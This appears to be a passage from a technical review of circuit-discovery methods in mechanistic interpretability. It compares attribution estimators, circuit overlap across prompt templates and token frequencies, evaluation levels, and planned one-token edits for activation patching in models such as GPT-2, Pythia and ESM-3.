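A changes most in the second step, when it has no influence on the output. Its true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, while the true effect of B is 1. EAP-IG gives A a score of 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 and B a score of 3 × 1/3 = 1, so it wrongly ranks A above B. CEAP gives the true values.

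Wu and colleagues compared the two methods in four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using four samples of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000. They searched each sentence template separately. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful. A better estimator therefore helps, but cannot remove the variation between prompts that remains when researchers calculate the effects exactly.

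The prompt template was a larger source of variation. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two groups by template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also varied by template in Pythia-160M and on the other two tasks.

One likely reason is that the templates put the edited word in different places. In "The teachers the parent", the edit changes the last word to "parents", so the noun's number is available at the position where the model predicts the verb. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the edit changes "senators" and "like" near the start, so attention heads have to move the information to the end. Two circuits for the same grammatical rule could differ because only one includes the heads that do this.

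Wu and colleagues cross-tested the circuits for these two prompts. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges, with an overlap of 0.13. The scores are the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones.

| Prompt | Full model | Own circuit | Other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

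The circuit from the second prompt works fairly well on the first, but the circuit from the first makes the model prefer the wrong verb on the second. This is stronger evidence of a real difference than low overlap alone, though it comes from a single pair chosen as an illustration.

Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the task has an unlimited number of possible templates. But many templates can share a circuit, so the number of templates alone doesn't establish this. In their agreement experiment, the templates fell into only two clearly separate groups. The result does show that averaging over templates can mix several circuits, and that a circuit may fail on a template the researcher never tried.

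They also found no strong evidence that training models with few nonzero weights merges the circuits for different templates. On a task of closing a quotation in Python code, the average overlap between templates' circuits was between 0.31 and 0.34 in these models, compared with about 0.37 in ordinary ones.

### Different edges that do the same work

Circuits that look different can be largely interchangeable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used the same corruption method throughout and varied how common the prompt's tokens were in the training data.

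Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, so the model had to continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaced the repeated five words with random ones of similar frequency. The prompts came from four frequency bands, plus a control set that mixed the bands in natural proportions. Running ACDC three times in each of these five conditions on each of the five models produced 75 circuits.

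The next table compares the overlap between circuits with a measure of how well their distinctive edges work on other bands.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

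To calculate transfer efficiency, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from a core of edges present in all five conditions. They added the edges found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose in that condition and in the others. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 in their own condition and by an average of 0.733 in the others, so the efficiency is 0.733 / 0.756, or 97 per cent. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01.

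Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. However, the transfer results indicate that the distinctive edges help almost equally with rare and common words, so the difference in overlap may not mean that the models process them differently. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to close at least 99 per cent of the gap between the core and the full circuits.

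Repeated searches within a single band gave a similar result. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges recurred in all three searches, but across the five models a circuit was almost exactly as accurate on the data from another search as on its own. Even within a band, no model reached an overlap of 0.8, the minimum that Méloux and colleagues suggest, so circuits can overlap less than that and still perform the same function.

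Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. When several edges can do the same job, as in the OR network but on a larger scale, a search that removes edges one at a time has to keep some and discard others, and small differences in the data can determine which ones it keeps.

A patching experiment that copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another with a different target word gave more direct evidence. In the four larger models, patching at the best layer made the output follow the donor prompt at least 94 per cent of the time. Whether the donor came from the same band changed this rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

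Some results don't fully support interchangeability. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands were 92.1 per cent accurate on higher-frequency words, but circuits from the two higher bands were only 71.7 per cent accurate on lower-frequency words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the low-frequency circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the high-frequency ones. They may well be right, but the smaller circuits lose accuracy on rare words, so they cannot fully replace the larger ones.

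The distinctive edges also had a small but statistically significant accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 in their own condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues regard it as a side effect of resampling, because it was not significant with zero or mean ablation. This argument is weak. The circuits in the three largest models barely worked under zero ablation. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models was larger, at about 0.05 to 0.07, but too variable to be significant.

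Bayat Makou and colleagues also studied subject-verb agreement, using one sentence structure and nouns of varying frequency. The distinctive edges again transferred well, with efficiencies of 94 to 99 per cent. This is compatible with the differences Wu and colleagues found between templates, because changing the vocabulary within one structure seems to leave the computation largely the same, while changing the structure can require different steps.

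Neither experiment shows that circuits from different one-token edits are interchangeable. Edits at different positions can remove different information, as the two lists of heads for the indirect object task showed. Bayat Makou and colleagues also kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so their circuits could not show whether an edge matters at only some positions.

### Testing edges or whole components

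A cross-test also depends on which activations the researcher keeps clean. Edge-level evaluation keeps clean activations only on the edges in the circuit. Source-level evaluation keeps them on all of a component's outgoing edges if at least one of those edges is in the circuit. If a head has 40 outgoing edges and only one is in the circuit, edge-level evaluation corrupts the other 39, while source-level evaluation leaves all 40 clean.

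Bayat Makou and colleagues measured accuracies of 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level and 0.51 to 0.99 at source level for the core of edges present in all conditions. The difference between the two levels was smallest in Pythia-70M, at 0.22, and largest in Pythia-1.4B, at 0.85. Source-level evaluation can therefore make a circuit look almost complete when it is missing most of the edges it needs.

Keeping extra edges can raise or lower the score. It lowered the indirect object circuit's score in Miller and colleagues' tests, possibly because some of the extra edges work against the right answer. Either way, source-level evaluation is a poor way to compare circuits from different corruptions. It treats circuits with different edges from the same heads as identical, so they pass a cross-test automatically.

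### A control with two known mechanisms

Finding no difference between mechanisms is informative only if the method can detect a difference when there is one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a task that requires two rules. Each prompt starts with a single cue token that indicates which rule applies. Under one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a given token and copy the token after it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table of token pairs memorised in training.

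Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers, seven of which learned both rules. In six of these seven, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not recall of the memorised table, while disabling the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. This confirmed, before they searched for any circuit, that the six models had two separate mechanisms.

The search and transfer tests detected the difference in all six. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. More importantly, adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other (transfer efficiency averaged −0.06).

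This shows that the method does not make all circuits look interchangeable. But attention heads and MLPs divide unusually cleanly, and two mechanisms that share most of their components would be harder to separate. In the word-copying experiment, the transfer test could reliably detect only accuracy advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

The corrupted prompts kept the cue and replaced the other tokens, so the search targeted components that carry out the rule. A one-token edit that changed only the cue would instead emphasise components that select the rule or respond to the selection.

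### Transfer in one direction

When one circuit works on another's prompts but the reverse fails, the first may contain a more general mechanism. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin et al., 2026) reports this pattern in ESM-3, a model trained on protein sequences in which each amino acid is one token. The model had to fill in a missing amino acid in a segment that occurs twice, either as an exact copy or with mutations. The exact copies came from both random and natural sequences.

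The circuits for exact copies needed about 14 per cent of the model's components, and the circuit for mutated copies needed about 17 per cent. The mutated-copy circuit was slightly more faithful on exact copies than the circuits found for them, but those circuits did not fully recover the model's performance on mutated copies. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the tasks share a core mechanism and that mutated copies require something extra. The overlap between the circuits supports this, since the larger one contained most of the components of the other two. But its size alone gives it some advantage, so comparing circuits of equal size would make the case stronger.

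The corruption used to find these circuits probably understates the importance of neurons that respond to a whole group of similar amino acids. It replaced every amino acid in the intact copy with the one that evolution most readily substitutes for it, which is usually chemically similar. The activation of such a neuron may therefore change little, giving it a low score, although Pomerants and colleagues still found some of these neurons. Replacing the copy with unrelated amino acids would also remove the chemical similarity, and comparing the two corruptions could show which components depend on it.

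They also repeated the search with different samples and analysed only the 149 of 1,152 heads that it consistently selected. This is a simple way to exclude heads selected by chance, but it can also exclude useful heads that substitute for each other, because each may appear in only some of the searches.

### Planning a set of edits

A planned set of one-token edits can separate properties that a single edit confounds. For example, a hypothetical model reads "Which is larger, 38 or 52?" and answers "52". Each number is one token, and the model has three relevant components. N holds the first number, R holds the relation the question asks about, and C compares the numbers and records whether the answer is in the first or second position. A later head copies the number from that position.

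The table shows what should happen when a researcher copies each component's activation from the edited prompt into the original run.

| Edit | Answer to edited prompt | Patching N | Patching R | Patching C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 → 41 | 52 | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| 38 → 71 | 71 | Changes answer | No effect | Changes answer |
| larger → smaller | 38 | No effect | Changes answer | Changes answer |
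| 52 → 67 | 67 | No effect | No effect | No effect |

No single edit identifies all three components. Changing 38 to 71 misses R, and changing "larger" to "smaller" misses N. Together, these two edits reveal both R and N and show that C depends on both the numbers and the relation. Changing 52 to 67 gives a new answer and would find the head that copies the answer, but it misses the comparison because the second number is still the larger one.

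The change from 38 to 41 is a negative control, an edit that should make no difference if the account is right. A large effect would suggest that the component carries something else or that patching itself disturbs the model. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the model might be less confident when the numbers are closer together.

Edits that leave the answer unchanged can also reveal intermediate steps. Swapping 38 and 52 changes two tokens but keeps the answer at 52. C now records the first position, so copying it into the original run would make the model answer "38". The position signal in the indirect object task behaved the same way. In both cases the normalised effect is useless, so the researcher should report the unnormalised change in the logit difference.

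Activations from unrelated prompts provide another check. If C records only the position of the answer, its activation on "Which is larger, 14 or 63?" should work as a replacement even though both numbers differ. Its activation on "Which is larger, 63 or 14?" should reverse the choice. If both replacements damage the model equally, the effect probably comes from mixing prompts rather than from the recorded position. For whole circuits, random circuits of the same size provide a similar check. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits for the copying task with 100 random ones, and theirs was always more accurate.

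Once each edit has produced a circuit, the researcher can test every circuit under every corruption:

F(i, j) = (C_ij − X_j) / (Y − X_j)

Here Y is the full model's output measure on the clean prompt, and X_j is the measure when every component's activation comes from corruption j. C_ij is the measure when the circuit found with corruption i keeps its clean activations and all activations outside it come from corruption j.

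Like normalised effects, these scores are on a different scale for each corruption. If Y is 4 and C_ij is 2, the faithfulness is 0.5 when X_j is 0 but 0.75 when X_j is −4. Pomerants and colleagues avoid this problem across their tasks by dividing each score on a task by the score of the circuit found for that task, and the same adjustment works across corruptions.

Averaging over prompts before dividing also helps, because it avoids outliers like those Miller and colleagues found. On one agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found that the faithfulness score was 0.27 away from its ideal value of 1 for a circuit of 31 edges, and about 80 away for a larger circuit.

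Shared benchmarks make methods comparable by pairing each clean prompt with a fixed corrupted prompt, so their rankings also depend on that pairing. These rankings may not carry over to other settings. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, one version of EAP-IG has the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods. On their copying task, however, EAP-IG circuits were far less accurate than ACDC circuits of the same size (0.02 compared with 0.88 in Pythia-1.4B). The tasks, search settings and corruptions all differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corrupted prompt. A benchmark could measure that effect by including several corruptions of each clean prompt and reporting separate scores for each corruption.
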